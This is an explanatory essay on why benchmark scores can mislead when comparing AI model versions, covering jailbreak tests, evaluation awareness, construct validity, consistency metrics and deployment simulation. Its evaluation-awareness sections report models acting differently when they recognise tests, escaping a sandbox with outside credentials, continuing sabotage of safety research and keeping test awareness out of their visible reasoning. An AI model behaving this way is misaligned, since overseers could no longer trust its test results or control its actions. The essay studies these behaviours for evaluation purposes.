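OpenAI's static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra is a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Attacker models wrote the prompts after OpenAI instructed them to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which a model refuses to give unsafe help. Astra scored high, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower. OpenAI says it expected the lower scores because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, and that those scores don't represent how the earlier models handle real traffic.

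Astra may also have an advantage from its training. A model trained on attacks from one attacker may learn to recognize that attacker's style without becoming harder to fool in general. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, one that had produced no training data. If Astra refuses the unfamiliar attacks about as often as the familiar ones, its resistance probably extends beyond what it saw in training. Readers need separate scores for the two halves to check this.

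Holding out an attacker doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage, because that attacker's prompts were aimed at them too. A fairer comparison lets the attackers adapt to each model. OpenAI also ran such a test, in which attackers read the model's replies and changed their approach over several turns. Astra again did better than its predecessors, against attackers quite different from those in its training. This test gives stronger evidence than the static one that Astra is harder to jailbreak, because the attackers could look for Astra's own weaknesses.

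Other comparisons have a milder form of the problem. OpenAI's factuality test for GPT-5.5 uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. A new version could score higher on this test partly because it makes its mistakes in other conversations. OpenAI's challenging-prompt set, introduced with GPT-5, also came from the failures of models that existed at the time, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between GPT-5 and earlier models. Comparisons between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 should be less affected, unless OpenAI has since added failures of GPT-5.4.

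Anthropic includes some real sessions in its audit, including ones that had led to reckless or destructive actions. It uses them sparingly, partly because a conversation written by one model can be unlike anything a newer model would have produced. A new version may then behave differently just because it is continuing another model's conversation.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for scores if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of the test scenarios, and fails at a rate $f_A$ when it recognizes the test and $f_U$ when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is

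$$F=a f_A+(1-a)f_U$$

Suppose two snapshots both fail 2% of the time when they recognize a scenario as a test and 10% of the time when they don't. If the old snapshot recognizes 20% of the scenarios, its measured failure rate is 8.4%. If the new one recognizes 60%, its rate is 5.2%. The measured rate drops by more than a third, but both snapshots would still fail 10% of the time for users, whose requests neither mistakes for a test.

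A better model can also look worse. Suppose the old snapshot recognizes 60% of the scenarios and the new one only 20%, while the new one's failure rate when unaware falls to 8%. The measured failure rate still rises from 5.2% to 6.8%. Any change in awareness therefore makes two versions harder to compare.

#### Does awareness change behavior?

Anthropic has tested how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by interfering with the model's internal signals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early example. Sonnet 4.5 called out the test or refused to continue in about 13% of an automated auditor's conversations, much more often than earlier models. When researchers weakened the internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least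 as well as previous Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for only part of the improvement over those models.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes similar findings from Anthropic's report on that later model. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the test results would be accurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because suppressing the awareness also removes any help it gives in spotting misuse.

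Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behavior, either. Anthropic examined the internal signals of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model appeared to regard a scenario as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. If a model breaks rules because it thinks a scenario is fake, its score would understate how well it behaves with real users, provided that it never mistakes a real system for a simulation.

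#### The level changes from version to version

How often Claude models say they suspect a test has gone both up and down within half a year. Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, said so in about 6% of audit transcripts, significantly more than earlier models. Opus 5, released in July, said so less than the models Anthropic compared it with, and Anthropic says it is unclear why. In September, Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models. In November, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict.

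The last of these updates also greatly improved a safety result. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Awareness of being tested could explain the whole drop only under extreme assumptions. If Mythos 5.1 never recognized the test, and Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly when it recognized the test and no better than Mythos 5.1 when it didn't, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognize about 85% of the scenarios as tests. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

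Voiced suspicion is also an incomplete measure, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and not always verbalized. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates internal signals into short descriptions. In a task about checking expense claims that didn't mention grading, the descriptions included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care about a double-counted receipt. The model's visible reasoning didn't mention a grader, and its final answer counted the receipt twice. A drop in voiced suspicion could therefore mean that a model recognizes fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which adds to this concern.

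The UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of this kind in Opus 5. In one of its tests, the model mentioned the possibility of testing only 9.8% of the time. But when the institute showed it pairs of transcripts, one real and one an imitation, Opus 5 identified the real one 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7.

Opus 5 also had the best result when the institute started models partway through sabotaging AI safety research. It actively continued the sabotage in two of 1,482 cases (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5 and 0.8% for Opus 4.7. The institute says it can't be confident that good results on its tests represent behavior in real use. Still, skill at spotting tests is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences, because Mythos 5 spotted tests better than Opus 4.7 and behaved far worse.

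#### Checking for it

To find out whether awareness has distorted a comparison, a tester has to measure it in both versions with the same method. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic checked the model's internal signals for signs that it was in a test, and separately asked the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be artificial. For each method, Anthropic calculated how often a test transcript scored higher than a real one, where 50% would mean that the method found no difference. Sonnet 5 could distinguish wholly invented conversations from real use, but by at least some of the measurements, it had more difficulty with scenarios based on real sessions or run with working tools in a real coding environment.

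One remedy is therefore to use more realistic scenarios. OpenAI's deployment simulations go further by replaying real conversations. Another remedy is to suppress the signals of awareness in both versions and compare their scores again. If the new version's lead disappears, awareness may have produced it. If the lead remains, it is better evidence that the model improved, though suppression often leaves some unspoken awareness in place.

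Sometimes it is best not to compare results at all. Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three extreme scenarios, in which models had the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explains that in all three scenarios the model often said it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent behavior in similar real situations.

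## Does the test measure reliability in the first place?

Suppose the shop confirms that the grader hasn't changed, no answers have leaked, and the new snapshot treats test requests like any others. The new snapshot is then better at passing the shop's items, but that means it is more reliable only if passing those items is a good measure of reliability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the quality the test is said to measure.

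### Valid for which claim?

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or trustworthiness. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer can check a typing test by watching new typists at work. A tester can't check an anxiety test this way, and instead has to predict how anxious people differ from others and see whether the scores differ in the same way. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor check of the prediction.

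Cronbach and Meehl also argued that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. The refund test may be good evidence that a snapshot calculates refunds correctly from short written requests, but almost no evidence that it protects customers' data. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark is "validated" without naming the claim it is meant to support.

In his 1989 handbook chapter *Validity*, Samuel Messick extended the idea to the decisions people base on scores. He distinguished two faults a test can have. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the quality, and construct-irrelevant variance means that its scores depend on something other than the quality. The refund test has both faults, because it contains no items about privacy and it fails a snapshot that calculates the right refund but writes the amount in a form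 the grader can't read.

In Michael Kane's approach, the tester writes down every step from the score to the claim or decision based on it, then looks for evidence where the argument is weakest. The shop's scoring is fairly safe, since the test has 1,000 items and the grader compares two amounts. The weak step is inferring from correct refunds that the assistant is trustworthy.

### Evidence that a version is more trustworthy

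Content evidence concerns whether the items cover everything important about the quality being measured. Correct refunds fall under only one of the seven characteristics NIST lists for a trustworthy system. To claim that the new snapshot is more trustworthy, the shop would also need items where the right response is to withhold another customer's address or to ignore a message from someone posing as the manager, and it would need to score those items separately.

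Convergent evidence comes from measuring the same quality in another way and getting similar results. Clerks could read a sample of each snapshot's conversations and count the mistakes without knowing the test scores. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship. The shop can't calculate a useful one from two snapshots, since any two points lie on a straight line. It can check only whether the same snapshot does better by both methods. To find out how closely the methods agree, it would need to use both on perhaps a dozen other models.

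A score should also be fairly independent of qualities it isn't meant to measure, and discriminant evidence shows whether it is. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by measuring several qualities, each by several methods. If scores on a multiple-choice test of honesty correlate more strongly with scores on a multiple-choice test of arithmetic than with the results of interviews about honesty, the honesty test may mostly measure skill at multiple-choice tests.

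Predictive evidence comes from comparing test scores with what happens afterwards, such as the number of wrong refunds each snapshot pays out. It is the most relevant evidence for the shop's decision, but it requires records from real use.

### What benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark developers gather such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches, screening by a language model and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 specialists then answered the same 21 questions about every paper.

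| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The last row means that about 370 of the 445 papers compared models without accounting for chance. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want. Almost half of the papers that defined what they measured used a definition that other researchers dispute. This problem was common in tests of alignment, which had targets such as "harmlessness". Two such tests can produce opposite results for a new version even if neither contains a mistake.

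Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real life, and 27.0% took at least some items from sources that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. The shop's staff may also have chosen easy numbers without noticing. Half the price of a $40 kettle is easy to calculate, but real orders include prices like $38.47 and discount codes.

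Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. The shop could ask each snapshot to write 50 given amounts in the required format. If the old snapshot often gets the format wrong and the new one never does, part of the gain on the refund test comes from better formatting rather than better handling of refunds.

The review's own ratings have measurement error. When two specialists rated the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only conference papers, so it doesn't show how carefully companies design the private tests they report in system cards.

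### When safety scores follow general ability

Discriminant evidence has been a particular problem for safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues investigated whether such tests measured anything apart from general capability. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability number per model, using the weighted average that best preserved the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability number.

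On many safety tests, including ones on ethics and truthfulness, models ranked in much the same order as they did on general capability. On a test of dangerous knowledge, where a higher score is worse, more capable models looked less safe. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, and they asked the designers of new safety tests to report how closely scores correlate with capability.

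Such gains are still useful. A customer who receives the right refund has no reason to care whether better arithmetic or greater caution produced it. But the overlap weakens the claim that the developer has made the model safer in a way that greater capability alone would not have.

A correlation across dozens of very different models may also disappear between two consecutive versions. Across a whole school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but within one class, shoe size predicts almost nothing about reading. Similarly, general capability may explain why a large model beats a tiny one on a safety test but not why one release beats the previous one.

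Later results are less uniform. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained less than half of the variance in models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. The 2024 finding is therefore a good reason to check each safety test for overlap with capability, but it can't show what any particular test measures now.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposed a statistical way to separate the two. Psychologists explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply their methods to language models, the strongest hidden "ability" tracks the model's size, which is an observable design choice. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict scores from size, but they leave out measurement error and so treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

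Kearns combined the two approaches. In simplified form, with one ability,

$$\theta_m=\beta\log N_m+u_m,\qquad s_{mb}=\lambda_b\theta_m+\varepsilon_{mb}$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of parameters in model $m$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, and $u_m$ is the part of that ability that size doesn't predict. The score on benchmark $b$, $s_{mb}$, depends on ability to the degree $\lambda_b$ and includes an error $\varepsilon_{mb}$. A developer who claims that a new version improved through better training, not just greater size, is making a claim about $u_m$.

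Kearns fitted the full version to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It described the scores more simply than the psychologists' approach did and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling laws did. It also removed the dominant factor that had correlated with model size. But the method requires results from many models of known size, and commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts. A good fit also doesn't prove that a hidden ability has the right name. If every test in the collection used a single run per item, none of the abilities the method found could represent consistency.

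### The same average with different consistency

Princeton University said in its comment to NIST that today's benchmark evaluations measure almost only accuracy. Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they succeed several times in a row on the same item. For example, one model might always pass the same 90% of items and always fail the rest, while another passes each item nine times out of ten.

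| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Items passed at least once in eight runs | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Items passed in all eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency, $(2p-1)^2$ | 1.00 | 0.64 |

If $p$ is an item's pass rate and runs are independent, the share of items passed in all of $k$ runs is $E[p^k]$, which testers call pass^k. The share passed at least once is $1-E[(1-p)^k]$, called pass@k. For model B with $k=8$, pass^k is $0.9^8$, or 43%, while pass@k is almost 100%, so a reader who sees "pass" in a report should find out which measure the tester used.

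An update can raise a model's average score while making it less consistent. Suppose the old snapshot always passes the same 90% of items and always fails the rest, while the new one has a 92% chance of passing each item on any run. The average score rises by two points, but the share of items passed in all of eight runs falls from 90% to 51%.

An average of $a$ limits pass^k to between $a^k$ and $a$, and models A and B are the two extremes. If the average is 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, but if it is 99.9%, the range is only 99.2% to 99.9%. Inconsistency matters less as accuracy approaches 100%, but few models get that close on difficult work.

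A tester needs at least eight runs of each item to measure pass^8. With ten runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no failure. An item that passed nine times out of ten gets 20%, because only 9 of the 45 possible groups leave out the failed run. An item that passed all ten gets 100%. Over many items with a true pass rate of 90%, the estimates average 43%, which matches their true pass^8 of 0.9^8.

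It isn't obvious that the shop should prefer model A. If 1,000 customers a day each ask once and the requests resemble the test, each model would produce about 100 wrong refunds a day. The shop could also reduce model B's errors by running it five times on every request and paying the amount that most runs agree on. If the errors were independent, that amount would be right about 99% of the time. Running model A repeatedly wouldn't help, because it would give the same answer each time.

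Model A still has an advantage because the shop knows which requests to send to a clerk. With model B, two customers with identical orders may get different refunds, which is hard to defend to the one who got less. The extended version of the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues describes this problem for an airline whose assistant approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

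Rabanser and colleagues published the first version of that study in February 2026. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested agents built on these models with two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. The study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

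Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To test it under altered conditions, the researchers reworded each task five ways, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the records for broken rules and harmful errors.

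They turned the results into twelve measures and combined most of them into three scores:

- **Consistency** averages how steady the outcomes, the sequence of actions and the use of resources were from run to run.
- **Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- **Predictability** is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

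Overall reliability is the plain average of these three.

#### What they found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Newer agents' confidence matched their overall success rate better, and they broke fewer rules. Most agents already coped well with failing tools. Many still did worse when someone reworded the task, and many could solve a task but not on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the failure the shop is worried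 about.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, lists the figures for all 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6%, and the most accurate agent ranks third in reliability.

#### Does the index measure reliability?

The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because an agent can score well on parts of the index while failing most of its tasks. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, better than most of the others, because it fails the same tasks every time. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% when someone rewords the tasks has the same robustness, 0.95, as one that falls from 80% to 76%. Weak agents therefore start with a fairly high reliability score, which leaves less room for improvement. The best agent falls short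 of perfect reliability by 0.13, which is 58% less than the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. For accuracy, the best agent's shortfall is 76% smaller than the worst agent's. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this measure, but the gap is much smaller than when comparing the ranges.

The published figures can also be used to check whether the reliability measures are distinct from accuracy. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Predictability is therefore nearly a second measure of accuracy, partly because it is calculated from the Brier score. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in the Brier score in 2024. Consistency and robustness are better evidence that the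 study measures something a benchmark score leaves out.

A narrower and more informative measure of confidence is the chance that an agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means that its confidence is no better than chance at separating the two. The 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest value. On GAIA, this measure has stagnated or fallen in newer models, even as their average confidence has moved closer to their actual success rate. Such an agent may report about 80% confidence on average and get about 80% of tasks right, while its confidence on a given task gives little indication of whether it succeeded.

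The study's first version also contained two faults of the kind it warns about. An error in the consistency formula gave zero to every task unless its five results were identical, so four successes out of five counted as no more consistent than three. Under the corrected formula, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Some agents could also reach GAIA's answers, either in a file stored beside the task or on websites that host copies. Princeton University credits four readers with reporting the formula error, and the researchers blocked access to the answers before the final version.

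A smaller distortion is that, with only five runs, chance makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. A task with a true pass rate of 50% should get a consistency score of 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. The researchers turned off random word choice wherever they could, which also makes the agents look more consistent than many would be in ordinary use.

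In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons their conclusion could be wrong. First, the choice of measures is partly subjective, though they settled the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability may be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Third, accuracy might become so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. For unsupervised agents whose mistakes would be serious, they put that point between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that current methods will reach it.

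The evidence suggests that accuracy and consistency can improve at different speeds, so a gain in one doesn't establish an equal gain in the other. The size of the difference is less certain because the study used two benchmarks, one way of building an agent for each, and only 26 customer-service tasks, each of which accounts for almost four points of the score.

### Easy questions that models must get right every time

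A failure on a hard task may show only that the task is too hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out that explanation in *Humanity's First Exam* by using questions that people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture, leaving out any with steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 such prompts in 20 subject areas, grouped into families of four closely related questions.

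The Google team tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, and each succeeded at least once in every family of related questions. When a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently, across its questions and over repeated tries, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. In a selection of 12 models, the weakest was consistent on 18.6% of families, although it succeeded at least once in more than 98% of them. Since it could answer a question of nearly every type, inability can't be the main reason for that gap.

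Some drop in score is unavoidable when a model has to be right several times. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The two figures are consistent, but the lower one matters more to someone who will use the model repeatedly.

The exam's results also depend on its content. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. These errors matter to a shop whose customers send photographs of damaged goods, but the average is a poor guide to an assistant that reads only text. The team also chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. The exam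 is therefore closer to a challenging-prompt set than to a sample of everyday questions, so 85.8% isn't an absolute rate.

Google says that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch in November 2026. This is compatible with the slow gains Rabanser and colleagues found, because they tried to exclude accuracy from their index. Succeeding every time on the exam requires both accuracy and consistency, so a more accurate model will usually do better even if its remaining errors are as scattered as before. The exam's approach is often more useful for choosing a version, because a model that consistently fails gets no credit. Separate measures of accuracy and consistency are helpful for finding out why a version improved.

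### Guessing instead of declining

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. An ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for declining, so it can't distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that invents something. AA-Omniscience, the factual test on which Claude Sonnet 5 declined more often than its predecessor, records the three outcomes separately. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses them to calculate what it calls the hallucination rate:

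$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

By this formula, Sonnet 4.6 guessed on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right and Sonnet 5 on about 50%.

Guessing rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The models ran at different effort settings, which could explain some of the differences, but probably not a gap as large as the one between 4% and 59%.

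A lower guessing rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest is wrong 6% of the time. The shop would need both the accuracy and the guessing rate, measured on refund requests instead of general knowledge.

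The shop would also have to decide when the assistant should decline. If a wrong refund costs the shop $30 on average and passing a request to a clerk costs $2, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in 15. This rule works only if the assistant is less confident about the requests it will get wrong. The shop should therefore compare the two snapshots' confidence on passed and failed items before using either snapshot to choose which requests go to a clerk.

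## Does a better score predict fewer failures in use?

A test can measure the right quality and still predict failures in use poorly, because its mix of items rarely matches the mix of real requests. Test writers look for hard cases, so a test contains a larger share of them than customers' requests, which are mostly easy.

### Weighting failures by frequency

Suppose the shop sorts its refund requests into kinds. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all requests, and a snapshot fails on a share $f_k$ of that kind, its failure rate in use is

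$$F=\sum_k w_k f_k$$

The failure rate on a benchmark is also a weighted sum of the failure rates $f_k$, but each weight is the share of test items that are of kind $k$. The failure rate on the benchmark and the failure rate in use can therefore move in opposite directions, even when the test measures every $f_k$ perfectly.

For example, suppose hard requests, such as messages that mix up two orders, make up 0.1% of the shop's traffic. The new snapshot halves the failure rate on them, from 20% to 10%, but its failure rate on ordinary requests rises from 0.01% to 0.03%. In 100,000 requests, the shop would see roughly these failures:

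| | Requests | Old snapshot's failures | New snapshot's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| **Ordinary** | 99,900 | 10 | 30 |
| **All** | 100,000 | 30 | 40 |

The score on a benchmark of hard requests would rise from 80% to 90%, but the shop would pay out a third more wrong refunds. Adding ordinary items to the test would hardly help. With 500 hard items and 500 ordinary ones, both snapshots would probably pass all the ordinary items, and the score would still rise from about 90% to 95%.

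Which snapshot is better depends on how common hard requests are. The two would fail equally often if hard requests made up about 0.2% of traffic. At 0.3%, total failures would fall from about 70 to 60 per 100,000 requests. The shop therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of a very small share, and its test can't provide one.

The shop may also care about some failures more than others. If a wrong refund costs $300 on a hard request and $30 on an ordinary one, the old snapshot's 30 failures cost $6,300 and the new one's 40 cost $3,900. A developer can therefore have good reason to focus on hard cases, even if the total number of failures rises.

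The mix of requests also changes over time. If a holiday sale doubled the share of hard requests to 0.2%, the old snapshot's failures would rise from 30 to 50 per 100,000 with no change in the model. Comparing failures before and after an update can therefore confuse the effect of different requests with the effect of the new version. An A/B test avoids this by giving each version a random share of customers during the same period.

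### Two harassment figures for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts, while OpenAI estimated that its grader would flag only 0.056% of the model's turns in conversations like recent real ones. The second percentage is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, where harassment hardly ever comes up. If GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of one group of requests and never produced harassment elsewhere, that group would have to make up only about 0.3% of turns to give an overall rate of 0.056%. The real mix is unknown, but the example shows how both figures could be correct.

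Absolute rates can be hard to compare too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% lower than the earlier estimate of 56 for GPT-5.5. Most of this difference probably comes from changes in how OpenAI makes the estimates. When it estimated both models' rates with the same method, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content on average and found no significant change for harassment. OpenAI says the changes also prevented it from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 estimates against real conversations after release.

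### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The method behind these estimates is deployment simulation. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined how well it had worked for OpenAI's models. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
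2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

Because the sample is random, each kind of request gets roughly its real weight, and nobody has to list the kinds in advance.

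The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and self-harm, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. A GPT-5 model did the grading.

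The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore provide little evidence about a shop whose customers send photographs through its own website.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

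Williams and colleagues could compare simulation with the challenging-prompt set in nine categories of harmful content. Across three updates, this gave 27 cases in which each method could predict a rise or a fall.

In 13 of those cases, the rate in real conversations rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging-prompt set predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them, and simulation did in 12. In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the challenging-prompt set was right 9 times and simulation 8, which is not much better than chance.

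Two of the categories show how differently the challenging-prompt set could perform:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harassment:** failures on challenging prompts | 24.1% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| **Harassment:** flags per 100,000 real replies | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| **Violent wrongdoing:** failures on challenging prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
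| **Violent wrongdoing:** flags per 100,000 real replies | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |

For harassment, the failure rates on the test and in use rose and fell together, although the rate in use more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 while the test rate rose by only about a fifth. For violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime), the two rates moved in opposite directions at every update. Some of the test changes are only a point or two and may be due to chance. The level of the test rate predicts failures in use no better than its changes do. GPT-5's test failure rate was 13 times as high for harassment as for violent wrongdoing, yet violent wrongdoing was slightly more common than harassment in its real replies.

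Three of the challenging-prompt set's six misses concern extremism. The set was saturated on this topic, since no version failed any extremism prompt. It therefore predicted no change each time, while the real failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. In the other ten cases, the set was right seven times and simulation nine times.

The evidence that simulation is better than the challenging-prompt set is weak. In five of the 13 cases with large changes, simulation was right and the challenging-prompt set was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent, but several come from the same update.

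A small change on the challenging-prompt set could also accompany a large one in use. OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 on the set, with significant improvements for non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. After release, GPT-5.4's rate of hateful replies was 39.0 per 100,000, compared with 17.8 for GPT-5.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, failures on the set fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

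In July 2026, the two methods again showed changes in different categories. On the challenging prompts, OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed much like their predecessors except on gore. Simulation predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful mental health responses. OpenAI tested for significance at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

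### How close were the predicted rates?

Simulation also gives an absolute rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a behavior with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for violent wrongdoing exactly matched the real rate of 15.9 per 100,000, while the forecast for harassment was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4.

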